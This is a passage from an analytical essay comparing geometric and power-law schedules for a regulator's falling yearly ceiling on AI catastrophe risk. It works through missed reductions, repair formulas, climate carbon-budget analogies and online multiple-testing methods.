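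His reasons for early work support large cuts at the start, which the power law requires when both schedules begin at the same rate. But he also expects more people to work on later risks, which supports the geometric schedule, since those people could make cuts that are not possible today.

We can quantify the two effects by extending the idea of logarithmic returns from the chance of solving a problem to the size of the hazard, a step Cotton-Barratt doesn't take. Suppose each doubling of all the safety work ever done cuts the hazard to a quarter. With the same amount of work every year, the hazard would fall in proportion to 1/t², like the tail of the power-law schedule. To keep up with the geometric ceiling, the accumulated work would have to grow by about 5 percent a year, or 148-fold in a century. Under this assumption, the field could meet the geometric schedule for as long as it kept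 growing at that rate, and could meet the power-law schedule even if it stopped growing.

### When the danger comes late

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a falling ceiling suits the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks that the early stages of an AI takeoff may be less dangerous than the later ones, where a takeoff is the period of rapid improvement once AI automates its own development. Its members write that "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". Going too fast is riskier then, and extra time is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

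In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. This is partly because Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes from the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses very quickly because AI is by then speeding up its own development.

A schedule that never rises leaves little room for a late peak in risk. The ceiling in every earlier year must be at least as high as the ceiling in year T, so the ceiling in year T can't exceed the total divided by T. With a total of 0.01, no such schedule can allow more than 0.001 in year 10 or 0.0001 in year 100.

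How close the two schedules come to that maximum depends on when the danger arrives. After 10 years, the geometric rate in the running example is 37 percent of the maximum and the power-law rate is 25 percent. These are the highest percentages that a geometric schedule and a power law with this exponent can reach. After 50 years the figures are 3 and 14 percent, and after 100 years they are 0.05 and 8 percent. If a regulator knew that the dangerous period was about a decade away, a geometric schedule would allow more risk during it, but a power law is the better hedge if the period could come at any time in the next century.

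Neither schedule could accommodate the takeoff in Gan's scenario. To permit full speed, a ceiling that never rises would have to be 1.20 a month for all 18 months, which adds up to 21.6, about 16 times the total hazard the lab would create. The shape of the schedule hardly matters over such a short time. In 18 months, the geometric ceiling of the running example falls by 14 percent and the power-law one by 24 percent, while the modelled hazard grows about 250-fold. Even the hazard at the start of the takeoff, equivalent to 0.056 a year, is 56 times the example's starting rate.

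A falling ceiling can still make sense, because a ceiling limits risk rather than predicting it. A low ceiling in a dangerous period would force developers to wait until they could proceed safely. Gan derives a minimum wait from the factor by which safety research has to reduce the final model's hazard. For the ceiling of about 5 percent a month, the factor is 57 and the minimum wait is 17 months, with all computing power devoted to safety. For the running example's starting rate, the same formula gives a factor of about 34,000 and a minimum of 44 months, even if the ceiling never falls. That is longer than the 30 months before a rival catches up in Gan's scenario.

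A regulator who expects risk to peak late could instead set a ceiling that starts low, rises for the dangerous period and falls afterwards, within the same total. But somebody would have to predict the date of the peak, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim that it had arrived.

Another option is to let developers save unused allowance. Gan points out that a monthly ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe only loosely. In the scenario, thirty months at the ceiling would allow a chance of up to 77 percent, although the modelled policy leaves 8 percent. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the probability directly. In the running example, developers who created no risk for ten years would have saved 0.0063 under the geometric schedule and 0.005 under the power-law one. But they could use it all in one year, perhaps the year when the AI Futures Project would most want them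 to slow down.

The AI Futures Project also has reasons for imposing limits before the dangerous period. A government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may not agree that the period has begun until companies are already in it. Early limits would give regulators practice and set a precedent. And while security is poor, staying longer at lower levels of capability gives competitors less to steal. None of these reasons requires a high starting ceiling. If the early stages really are safer, a low early ceiling is easy to meet and leaves more of the total for later.

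### Can a regulator count on a steep decline?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) questions whether there is good reason to expect risk to fall at all. He examines the view that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity gets through a dangerous period. People who hold this view usually think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Thorstad replies that later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

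Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the hazard to fall anyway. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity, for example, would make governments count the interests of all humanity instead of only their own citizens. But a country with 5 percent of the world's population would then have only 20 times as many people to consider, so reducing existential risk could become at most 20 times as important to it. Even if the hazard also fell by a factor of 20, which is a generous assumption, that would be enough for only the first 30 years of the geometric schedule or the first 35 of the power-law one.

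Another is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad cites Ord's estimate that over the next century natural existential risk is one in 10,000, while total existential risk is one in six. A small colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

The third is economic, and he considers it probably the best. In an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, and risk eventually falls exponentially. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the dangers people worry about most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The result also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, although each country would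 rather let others pay for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands this criticism. The first objection no longer applies, because better technology now raises the hazard directly. The objection about real governments still applies, because the model relies on a planner who chooses the best policy and assumes that technological progress always makes it possible to lower the hazard without reducing consumption. If that assumption fails, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

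Thorstad calls the three arguments inconclusive. The 2022 paper describes the hypothesis as probably false, but the later version, *High risk, low reward*, says only that it is not well supported. Both versions set aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. That is a large omission for a ceiling on AI risk, but the possibility is hardly a reason for confidence, since developers would first have to build such a system safely.

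Thorstad's examples start from a risk of 20 percent a century, which later falls to 1, 0.1 or 0.01 percent, a reduction of 20-, 200- or 2,000-fold. The power-law ceiling's 109-fold fall over a century is within that range, but the geometric ceiling's 20,000-fold fall is ten times the largest reduction in his examples. If Thorstad is right that nobody has given good grounds for expecting the reductions in his examples, a regulator certainly shouldn't count on a 20,000-fold one.

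Both schedules also depend on future regulators, because today's regulator can enforce this year's ceiling, but the total stays within 0.01 only if every successor enforces theirs. Thorstad's later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), describes it as a mistake to focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period when valuing efforts to reduce existential risk.

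Doubts about a steep decline count more against the geometric schedule, but they also apply to the power law. The geometric ceiling falls to a hazard of one in 100,000 a year after 46 years, and the power-law ceiling does so after 90. If safety improves for decades but nobody can get the hazard below that level, developers can comply from then on only by using less AI, or none.

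## What a missed year costs

In a missed year, the scheduled reduction does not happen. The effect depends on what follows. The regulator may hold the ceiling for a year and then resume the schedule, so that every later ceiling arrives a year late. It may instead require developers to return to the original schedule at once by making two years' reductions in one. Or the ceiling may fall on time while developers exceed it. We can calculate the effect in all three cases from one quantity, the reserve.

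### The reserve

The reserve is the number of years developers could use the full current ceiling before using up the remaining total. It equals the remaining total divided by the current yearly rate. On the first day of a schedule, it equals what Eubanks calls years at risk.

Under the geometric schedule of the running example, the remaining total after t years is 0.01·e^(−t/10) and the rate is 0.001·e^(−t/10). The reserve, which is the remaining total divided by the rate, is therefore always 10 years. Under the power-law schedule, the remaining total is 0.1/(10 + t) and the rate is 0.1/(10 + t)², so the reserve is 10 + t years, which is 20 years at year 10 and 40 years at year 30.

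Under the geometric schedule, holding the ceiling constant for one year always uses 10 percent of the remaining reserve. Under the power-law schedule, it uses 10 percent at the start, 5 percent at year 10 and 2.5 percent at year 30.

Each year that passes uses up one year of the reserve, R, and each cut in the ceiling makes the remainder last longer. If the ceiling is falling at a rate k, the reserve changes by kR − 1 years per year. The geometric schedule has k = 1/R, so its reserve stays constant. The power law with p = 2 has k = 2/R, so its reserve grows by a year every year. During a hold, k is zero and the reserve shrinks by a year every year. The power law's reserve grows because it cuts the ceiling faster than the remaining total requires, initially by 20 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for the geometric schedule.

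A very steep geometric schedule has almost no reserve. Suppose a regulator halves the ceiling every year. After a year with a ceiling of c, the remaining ceilings are c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on, which add up to c. If the regulator repeats that year's ceiling just once, developers are allowed to use up all the risk that was left for later years. If the ceiling fell by 10 percent a year instead of 50, it would take nine repeats to use up the remaining total.

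### Late restarts, catching up and overruns

The table shows how much of the remaining total each kind of miss uses beyond what the schedule allowed. The figures are calculated assuming that every miss begins at year 10.

| What happens from year 10 | Geometric, 1 year | Power-law, 1 year | Geometric, 5 years | Power-law, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, then resume late | 10% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
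| Hold, then return to the original path | 0.5% | 0.2% | 11% | 5% |
| Run at twice the ceiling, then comply | 9.5% | 4.8% | 39% | 20% |

If developers resume the schedule late, they add the held year's full risk to the total, because the whole remaining schedule is still to come. Returning to the original path after a single year adds very little risk, since developers exceed the schedule only by the reduction they failed to make. Under the geometric schedule, they then have to lower the next year's ceiling by 18 percent instead of 9.5. After a five-year hold, they would have to cut the rate by 39 percent at once.

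A missed year early on uses more of the total under the power-law schedule, because its first reductions are larger and missing one leaves developers further above the path. A one-year hold at the start, followed by a return to the path, uses 0.9 percent of the total under the power law and 0.5 percent under the geometric schedule. After about four years, a missed year uses more under the geometric schedule.

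An overrun may last much longer than a year because the published ceilings don't show it. If the true hazard is always twice the ceiling, the total over all time is 0.02 under either schedule, but developers pass the intended total of 0.01 after 6.9 years under the geometric schedule and after 10 years under the power law. If the hazard is always only a tenth above the ceiling, they pass it after 24 years under the geometric schedule and after 100 under the power law, so assessors have longer to notice a small overrun under the power law.

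If developers discover after five years that the hazard has been double the ceiling all along, they will have used 79 percent of the total under the geometric schedule. Even if they comply from then on, the reserve is 3.5 years instead of 10. Under the power law, they will have used 67 percent, and the reserve is 7.5 years instead of 15.

A hold also assumes that the hazard does not rise. It could rise in a year without safety progress, as some measures of AI behaviour have worsened from one model to the next. If the hazard doubled over a year instead of falling, the reserve under the geometric schedule would drop from 10 years to 4.3. If it kept doubling every year, developers would use up the total in just under three years. A larger reserve gives little protection against yearly doubling. At year 30 the power-law reserve is 40 years, but it would run out in 4.8.

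### Repairing the total

A regulator who wants to keep the original total after a hold has to make later ceilings fall faster. Let the rate at the start of the hold be h, with a remaining total of h/k. After D years at that rate, developers have used hD, which leaves

h/k − hD = h(1 − kD)/k.

An exponential decline that starts from h at a new rate k′ uses h/k′ in all. Setting the two equal gives

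k′ = k/(1 − kD).

In terms of the reserve, the new rate is 1/(R − D). By the same reasoning, the power law with p = 2 has a new time scale of R − D years and an initial rate of decline of 2/(R − D).

Year 10 is a convenient date for a comparison, because both ceilings are then falling at exactly 10 percent a year.

| Length of hold from year 10 | New rate, geometric | New initial rate, power-law |
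|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 years | 20% | 13.3% |
| 9 years | 100% | 18.2% |
| 10 years | impossible | 20% |

These rates are continuous, so a rate of 11.1 percent lowers the ceiling by 10.5 percent over a year, and a rate of 20 percent lowers it by 18.1 percent. The geometric rates stay constant forever, while the power-law rates start to shrink immediately.

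Holding the ceiling for ten years on the geometric schedule uses up the remaining total, so every later ceiling would have to be zero. In practice the limit would come sooner. If developers can't reduce the hazard faster than some maximum rate m, an exponential decline can keep to the total only while the remaining risk would last at least 1/m years at the current ceiling. With a maximum of 20 percent a year, a regulator could hold the ceiling for five years on the geometric schedule, or for fifteen years starting at year 10 of the power-law schedule.

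A repair moves the burden to the years after a fixed crossing point. However long the hold lasts, the repaired geometric ceiling falls to 36.8 percent of the held level ten years after the hold began. Before then it is higher than it would have been without the hold, and afterwards it is lower. Twenty years after the start of a five-year hold, it is 5 percent of the held level instead of 13.5 percent. The repaired power-law ceiling crosses its original path at 25 percent of the held level, one full reserve after the hold began. For a hold at year 30, the crossing comes 40 years later, so people who had no part in the original decision would bear much of the burden.

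The schedules differ more after repeated misses than after a single one. Once a regulator has repaired a geometric schedule after a one-year hold, its reserve is nine years and stays there until another hold reduces it to eight, even if that hold comes fifty years later. The tenth missed year uses up the total, no matter how far apart the misses are. Under a repaired power law with p = 2, each year of compliance restores the year of reserve that a hold takes away.

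A regulator could repair a geometric schedule with a power law. After a one-year hold the reserve is nine years, and an exponent of 2 would keep the total and let the reserve grow again. But the ceiling would at first have to fall at 22 percent a year, about twice as fast as with the exponential repair, just after the regulator had failed to deliver a 10 percent cut.

### Which schedule suffers more

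A missed year looks less serious under the power-law schedule than under the geometric one when we measure it against what remains of the total. The result is different when we measure it against the original total.

| Hold of one year at | Geometric, share of remainder | Power-law, share of remainder | Geometric, share of original total | Power-law, share of original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
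| Year 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Year 10 | 10% | 5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Year 30 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.50% | 0.63% |
| Year 50 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Year 100 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0005% | 0.08% |

A missed year adds one more year of risk at the current rate. From about year 25, that rate is higher under the power-law schedule than under the geometric one, so a missed year adds more to the probability of catastrophe, though that addition is a smaller share of the schedule's remaining risk.

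If the regulator simply resumes late, the damage is the added hazard, which is tiny by year 100 under either schedule. If the regulator is determined to keep the total within 0.01, the share of the remainder is the better measure, because it determines how much faster every later ceiling has to fall. By that measure, a missed year under a geometric schedule is as serious in the second century as in the first decade, even though hardly any risk remains by the second century. At such late dates, a sensible regulator would probably let the total grow by one part in 200,000 instead of tightening the rule forever, so this measure overstates how fragile a geometric schedule is in practice.

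Under both schedules, early misses add the most to the total. A hold in the first year adds as much as 20 holds at year 30 under the geometric schedule, or 16 under the power law.

### When misses happen at random

A regulator planning over many decades should expect to miss some reductions without knowing which. Suppose each scheduled reduction fails independently with probability q. After a failure, the regulator tries again the following year and resumes the schedule late.

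Call the yearly ceilings c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, with sum B. Each ceiling stays in force until a reduction succeeds. It certainly lasts one year, lasts a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. Its expected duration is therefore

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) years.

The expected total is B/(1 − q), the sum of each ceiling times its expected duration, so it does not depend on the shape of the schedule. In the running example, the expected total under both schedules rises from 0.01 to 0.0111 if one reduction in ten fails, and doubles to 0.02 if half fail.

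The schedules differ only in the spread of the total. The duration of each ceiling has a variance of q/(1 − q)², so the standard deviation of the total is √q/(1 − q) times the square root of c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …. This sum of squares is larger when a few ceilings hold most of the risk. With q = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.00079 under the geometric schedule and 0.00064 under the power law. A plain 1/t² schedule, which puts 61 percent of the total into its first year, has a standard deviation of 0.0022.

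Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a government that opposes the rule might block reductions for a whole term. Runs of failures do not change the expected total if they are equally likely at every step. If each step has a 1-in-45 chance of a five-year hold, the expected total is again 0.0111 under either schedule, but both standard deviations roughly double.

The shapes matter if failures are more common at certain times. If half the reductions in the first ten steps fail, when the regulator is inexperienced, and none fail later, the expected total rises by 63 percent under the geometric schedule and 50 percent under the power law. If none fail for 50 years and half fail from then on, because people have lost interest, the expected total rises by 0.7 percent under the geometric schedule and 17 percent under the power law.

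Larger reductions may also be more likely to fail, which would make misses more likely under the power law in the early years and under the geometric schedule later on. These effects almost cancel. If the chance of missing a reduction is twice its size (19 percent for a cut of 9.5 percent), the expected total rises by 23.5 percent under the geometric schedule and by 24.1 percent under the power law. The increases are similar because the expected addition from each step is roughly proportional to the ceiling times its percentage reduction, which is the amount by which the ceiling falls. Those amounts add up to the first ceiling for any schedule that falls to zero, and both schedules start at nearly the same level.

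All this assumes that the regulator lets the total grow. If it repairs the total after every miss, the geometric schedule is certain to fail eventually, because the tenth miss exhausts the total. With q = 0.1, that takes 100 years on average. Under the repaired power law, the reserve rises by a year after each success and falls by a year after each miss, and the chance that it ever reaches zero is (q/(1 − q))^10 for any q below one half. Even if 30 percent of reductions fail, that chance is about one in 4,800. But early misses under the repaired power law could require initial cuts of 40 percent a year or more, which would probably fail more often than cuts of 10 percent.

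### The same equations in climate policy

Nobody has data on missed years under an AI risk ceiling, but climate scientists have been solving the same equations for over a decade. Stocker (2013) explains in *The closing door of climate targets* that peak warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. A temperature target therefore implies a fixed total of emissions. If emissions are now E a year and decline exponentially at a rate s, the future total is E/s, just as the total hazard is h/k.

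Stocker assumes that emissions grow at a constant rate until some year and then decline at a constant rate forever. According to the extracts in Energy Skeptic's *Climate Change deadlines*, emissions would have had to fall by almost 3.2 percent a year from 2020 to keep warming below 2 °C. Starting in 2032 more than doubles the required rate, and after 2044 the target can no longer be met.

We can reproduce these results from the inputs that Skeptical Science lists for Stocker's calculation: 530 billion tonnes of carbon emitted by 2009, emissions of 9.3 billion tonnes that year, growth of 1.8 percent a year, and 2 °C of warming for every trillion tonnes. The reserve is 31.5 years in 2020 and 14.6 years in 2032, so the required rates are 3.2 and 6.9 percent. Twelve years of delay use up almost 17 years of reserve because emissions keep growing. If emissions stayed level from 2020, the repair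 formula would give a required rate of 5.1 percent in 2032. The difference between 5.1 and 6.9 percent is due to letting the danger grow during the delay rather than holding it level.

Stocker also cites economic models in which emissions can't fall faster than about 5 percent a year. With that limit, a target is out of reach once its reserve drops below 20 years, and the 2 °C target becomes unachievable after 2027 rather than 2044. The deadline for starting to lower a risk ceiling is likewise the last date on which an attainable rate of reduction would still be enough.

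In *Global climate goals for temperature, concentrations, emissions and cumulative emissions*, Raupach, Harman and Canadell (2011) use the reserve itself, which they call the quota time scale. In 2010 it was 47 years for an even chance of staying below 2 °C. They describe delay as a "buy now, pay later" approach to the budget, and their delayed paths show the same crossing point as our repaired ceilings. With a reserve of about 50 years, emissions must fall to about 60 percent of the initial level after 35 years, almost regardless of when the effort begins.

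In their paths, unlike Stocker's, emissions turn gradually from growth to decline, because policy first has to overcome the existing trend. The reserve has to equal (2m + r)/m², where r is the initial growth rate and m is the rate of decline that emissions eventually reach. With a reserve of 50 years and growth of 2 percent, m is 4.8 percent, whereas an immediate exponential decline would need only 2 percent. For a hazard that is initially level, with the running example's reserve of ten years, m is 20 percent a year instead of 10. If the hazard is initially growing at 10 percent a year, m is 24 percent. So a ceiling that starts falling on its first day will be missed immediately unless safety is already improving fast enough that day.

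The geometric schedule requires a decline of 9.5 percent a year, indefinitely. Historical declines in emissions have been slower and brief. Raupach and colleagues mention reductions of 4 to 5 percent a year in Sweden and France in the early 1980s, and around 7 percent a year during the collapse of the Soviet Union, with widespread hardship. Each lasted a few years and was a side effect of something else. We can't infer from these cases how fast AI developers could reduce a hazard, since the pace of emission cuts depends on power stations and vehicles that last for decades. But they do show that large economies have rarely kept up a decline as steep as 9.5 percent a year, even for a few years.

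The reserve for 2 °C has since shrunk much as the delay calculations suggest it would. The Global Carbon Project, which publishes an annual account of emissions, estimated that 1,055 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide remained in January 2026, or roughly 25 years at current emissions. That is about 22 years less than the 2010 figure, a drop that took 15 years, although the two estimates use different methods. To stay within the total, emissions would now have to fall exponentially by about 4 percent a year, almost double the earlier rate of 2.1 percent.

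The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion. That is a reserve of 3.5 years, so emissions would have to fall by a quarter every year, starting now, to stay within the budget. The running example's reserve of ten years is closer to the 12 years that remained for 1.7 °C in January.

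The same release also illustrates how a year can look like progress without bringing a lasting reduction. Fossil emissions are set to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use, but total emissions are set to rise because of peat fires and forest degradation. Developers might similarly meet one year's ceiling because of a chip shortage or a fall in demand. That would lower the cumulative risk but make the next reduction no easier.

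### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

Governments that miss a temperature target can set a higher one. Stocker's *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators* estimates that the target has to rise by about 0.4 °C for every decade of delay if later efforts are no more ambitious. Such a delay is equivalent to resuming a risk schedule late. In the running example, holding the ceiling at its initial level for the first ten years would double the cumulative total. People would feel the extra warming, but nobody could observe the difference between a 1 percent and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator could therefore raise the risk total repeatedly without any visible consequence until the catastrophe happened.

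Carbon budgets also allow for overshoot, at least in principle, because people can remove carbon dioxide from the air. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports UN figures showing that a return to 1.5 °C by the end of the century requires greenhouse gas emissions to be 18 percent below the 2025 level by 2030, 45 percent below it by 2035 and 69 percent below it by 2040. That works out at yearly reductions of about 4, 8 and 11 percent in successive five-year periods, so the percentage rate of reduction rises, whereas it stays constant in a geometric schedule and falls in a power law. In practice removal is still marginal, as new removal technologies offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Hazard has no equivalent of removal. A very safe year can make up for a dangerous one in the cumulative total, but nothing done later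 changes the chance that the dangerous year would have ended in catastrophe.

Carbon budgets and risk ceilings also differ in what is hard to measure. Scientists can estimate emissions from fuel use and land records, and the main uncertainty is how large the budget should be. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the remaining budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C stayed at 130 billion tonnes although the world emitted about 42 billion in 2025, because a reassessment found less human-induced warming than expected. With a risk ceiling, the regulator chooses the total, so new science can't enlarge it, but how much of it developers have already used is uncertain. If assessors raised their estimate of past hazard by half after five years, the reserve under the geometric schedule would immediately fall from 10 years to 6.8, even though no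 developer had changed its behaviour.

The most important difference from carbon budgets is that risk people have already survived adds nothing to the risk they still face. Carbon dioxide emitted decades ago still warms the planet, so an earlier delay is a physical reason for faster cuts today. Suppose a regulator holds the first ceiling of the geometric schedule for five years and no catastrophe occurs. If it then resumes the original schedule, the survivors face a total risk of 0.01, the same as people faced at the beginning. If it instead keeps to the original total, they face 0.005, but the ceiling has to fall twice as fast. The survivors might want the lower risk for its own sake, but the excess risk their predecessors took gives them no reason to want it.

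Once people survive a missed year, its risk has passed. This weakens the case for strict repair, and so weakens the argument that a geometric schedule is fragile. But if every generation may stop counting the risk it has survived, each can allow itself another 0.01, and the total no longer limits anything. A regulator might therefore still insist on repair to deter the next missed year.

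## Simulations that divide a fixed total over an endless sequence

Statisticians have to divide a fixed total over an endless sequence when researchers keep testing new hypotheses indefinitely. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, for example, switches off one mouse gene after another and tests what changes. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of data at least as extreme if the gene made no difference, and researchers announce a discovery when the p-value falls below a chosen level. If that level is always 5 percent, 100 tests of genes that do nothing will produce about five false positives.

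A researcher who wants at most a 5 percent chance of ever announcing a false positive has to divide that 5 percent among all their tests, including ones not yet planned. The simplest method, alpha-spending, gives test t a level of 0.05·γ_t, where the shares γ_t sum to one. The shares correspond to the yearly ceilings on AI risk, and the first false positive corresponds to the catastrophe.

Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, describe a variant that matches the ceiling problem exactly. Test t gets a level of 1 − (1 − α)^γ_t, where α is the total allowance and γ_t is the test's share of it. If the tests are independent and none of the effects is real, the chance of never announcing a false positive is (1 − α) raised to the sum of the shares. The shares sum to 1, so this chance is 1 − α. The calculation is equivalent to adding hazards, and an α of 5 percent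 corresponds to a total hazard of 0.0513.

A larger share of the total makes a test better able to detect a real effect, much as a higher ceiling leaves more room for useful work on AI. But a false positive is reversible, because someone can repeat the experiment and withdraw the claim, so statisticians can accept totals of 5 or even 20 percent. Their simulations can show how the shape of a schedule divides the ability to detect effects between early and late tests, but we can't use them to decide how large a total to accept for an irreversible event.

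### Splitting 5 percent

Suppose a researcher divides 5 percent in the same proportions as the running example. The first test gets 9.5 percent of the total under the geometric schedule, which is a level of 1 in 210, and 9.1 percent under the power law, or 1 in 220. Suppose every effect is real and lies, on average, three standard errors above zero. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measurement. At a level of 1 in 210, a measurement must exceed 2.59 standard errors to count as a discovery, which happens 66 percent of the time. A single test that used the whole 5 percent would succeed 91 percent of the time.

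The table repeats this calculation for later tests.

| Test | Level, geometric | Chance of detection | Level, power-law | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 210 | 66% | 1 in 220 | 65% |
| 10 | 1 in 520 | 54% | 1 in 760 | 50% |
| 50 | 1 in 28,000 | 17% | 1 in 7,100 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 in 4.2 million | 2% | 1 in 24,000 | 18% |
| 200 | 1 in 92 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 88,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 2 million | 3% |

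The chance of detection drops below 5 percent at test 81 under the geometric schedule and at test 533 under the power law. The geometric schedule yields slightly more detected effects in total until about the 45th test. After 100 tests, the total is 23 under the geometric schedule and 30 under the power law. After 1,000 tests, the geometric total is still 23, while the power-law total is 85.

The researcher could compensate by collecting more data, since larger samples shrink the standard error. To have an even chance of detection at test 1,000, the researcher would need about 30 times as much data as at test 1 under the geometric schedule, and 3.5 times as much under the power law. An increase of only 3.5 times is enough for a level over 9,000 times stricter because extreme random errors are very rare in a normal distribution. We have no reason to think that AI developers could cut a hazard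 9,000-fold with 3.5 times the effort, so useful capacity under a falling risk ceiling might disappear much sooner than in this example.

The choice of shape can determine which discoveries are made. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) applies several rules to STAMPEDE, a real prostate cancer trial that adds new treatments over time. The second comparison, of the drug docetaxel, had a p-value of 0.006, and the sixth, of abiraterone, had a p-value of 0.001. Dividing 5 percent equally among a maximum of 20 treatments gives each a level of 0.0025, which is enough to detect abiraterone but not docetaxel.

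Both schedules in the running example would give the same result. A plain 1/t² schedule would reverse it, because its level would be 0.0076 for the second test and 0.0008 for the sixth. The researchers would have found the earlier drug and missed the later one, even though the evidence for the later one was stronger.

### Which exponent detects the most

Tian and Ramdas also prove that when shares are proportional to t^(−q), an endless run of tests always detects more real effects with a smaller q, provided that q stays above 1. In a finite run, q can also be too low, because much of the allowance is left unused. The best q moves towards 1 as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that real effects are equally strong and equally common throughout.

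The simulations use 1,000 tests, a total allowance of 20 percent and effects of four or five standard errors. The proportion of effects that are real ranges from 10 to 90 percent, and each result is an average over 2,000 trials. The main experiments divide the allowance in proportion to 1/((t+1)·log²(t+1)), which eventually declines more slowly than any power law with a finite sum. Others use power laws with exponents of 2 and 1.1.

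For alpha-spending, we can calculate the chance of detecting a real effect directly from their formula, and it doesn't depend on how many of the effects are real. The next table gives this chance for effects of four standard errors. It includes the running example's two schedules for comparison, though Tian and Ramdas did not test them.

| Shares | Detected, first 10 tests | Detected, all 1,000 tests | Allowance unspent after 1,000 |
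|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, running example | 96% | 7% | practically none |
| t^(−2) | 91% | 24% | 0.1% |
| t^(−1.6) | 93% | 37% | 1% |
| 1/((t+1)·log²(t+1)) | 92% | 38% | 7% |
| Power-law, running example | 95% | 43% | 1% |
| t^(−1.1) | 90% | 49% | 47% |
| Equal shares for 1,000 tests | 68% | 68% | none |

All the endless schedules do well at the start, with detection rates within six percentage points of each other, but over the whole run their rates range from 7 to 49 percent. The best plain power law for a run of this length has an exponent of about 1.15 and detects 50 percent. The running example's power law comes close even with an exponent of 2, because its time scale of ten tests keeps it from using most of the allowance on the first few tests.

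If the researcher knows in advance that there will be exactly 1,000 tests, equal shares outperform every declining schedule in the table. Robertson and colleagues report that procedures with a fixed maximum number of tests always have more power than their default versions, which allow for endless tests, and that the gain can be substantial for fewer than 100 tests. Likewise, a flat risk ceiling makes sense if the regulator knows when the danger will end.

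These comparisons value early and late discoveries equally. If early ones matter more, a steeper schedule may be better. Tian and Ramdas show that when the frequency and strength of real effects vary in a known way, the best shares vary with them. Setting a risk ceiling this way would require knowing in advance which years offer the most benefit per unit of risk.

### Rules that earn allowance back

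Much of the research on online testing has the looser goal of limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of announced discoveries that are false. Under this goal, each new discovery restores some of the researcher's allowance for errors.

The best-known rule of this kind is LORD, from Javanmard and Montanari's *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016). It starts like alpha-spending, with any non-increasing sequence of shares that sums to one. After a discovery, the researcher receives a new allowance and divides it over the following tests by restarting the same sequence from its first share. A regulator who restarts a power law receives no new allowance, so later generations get less.

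Because each allowance only has to last until the next discovery, the best sequence depends on how often discoveries come and how much smaller shares reduce the chance of detection. For normally distributed measurements, Javanmard and Montanari's analysis gives shares proportional to log t/(t·e^√(log t)). By calculation, this sequence never declines faster than a power law with an exponent of about 1.06. It would leave roughly 70 percent of an allowance unused after 1,000 tests without a discovery.

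They also derive a sequence for the case where cutting the level to a quarter halves the chance of detection. The best shares are then proportional to (log t/t)², so they fall almost as fast as a power law with an exponent of 2. The best exponent for a risk ceiling would depend on how much useful activity developers lose as the ceiling falls, which nobody has measured.

Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, tested the effect of the exponent s in sequences proportional to t^(−s). SAFFRON uses none of the error allowance on a test whose p-value is small enough to look promising. The allowance therefore lasts longer, so they chose steeper sequences to use more of it early. They ran 1,000 tests at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, averaged over 200 trials, with both normal and non-normal data. SAFFRON outperformed competing methods when real effects were common, and the choice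 of sequence made little difference. Reviewing these experiments, Robertson and colleagues conclude that slower declines led to more detections, although the usual default for SAFFRON is an exponent of 1.6.

The same paper comes closest to comparing a geometric schedule with a slower one. The original alpha-investing rule, an ancestor of LORD, sets each level to a fraction of the remaining allowance. If the fraction is constant, the levels fall almost geometrically until the next discovery. Ramdas and colleagues replaced this rule with one that uses a fixed sequence of shares, and detected about as many effects, sometimes more, with steadier levels. However, they attribute the steadiness to another feature of their rule, which is that an extra discovery can never lower a later level. The two rules also respond differently to discoveries, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shape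 of the decline.

In their own simulations, Robertson and colleagues compared alpha-spending with the rules that restore allowance after discoveries. They ran 1,000 tests with a 5 percent limit, varied the share of real effects from 1 to 90 percent, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Real effects varied in strength, averaging three standard errors. Alpha-spending and LORD++, an improved version of LORD, used the slow sequence for normal data. SAFFRON and ADDIS, a related rule that also discards the least promising tests, used an exponent of 1.6.

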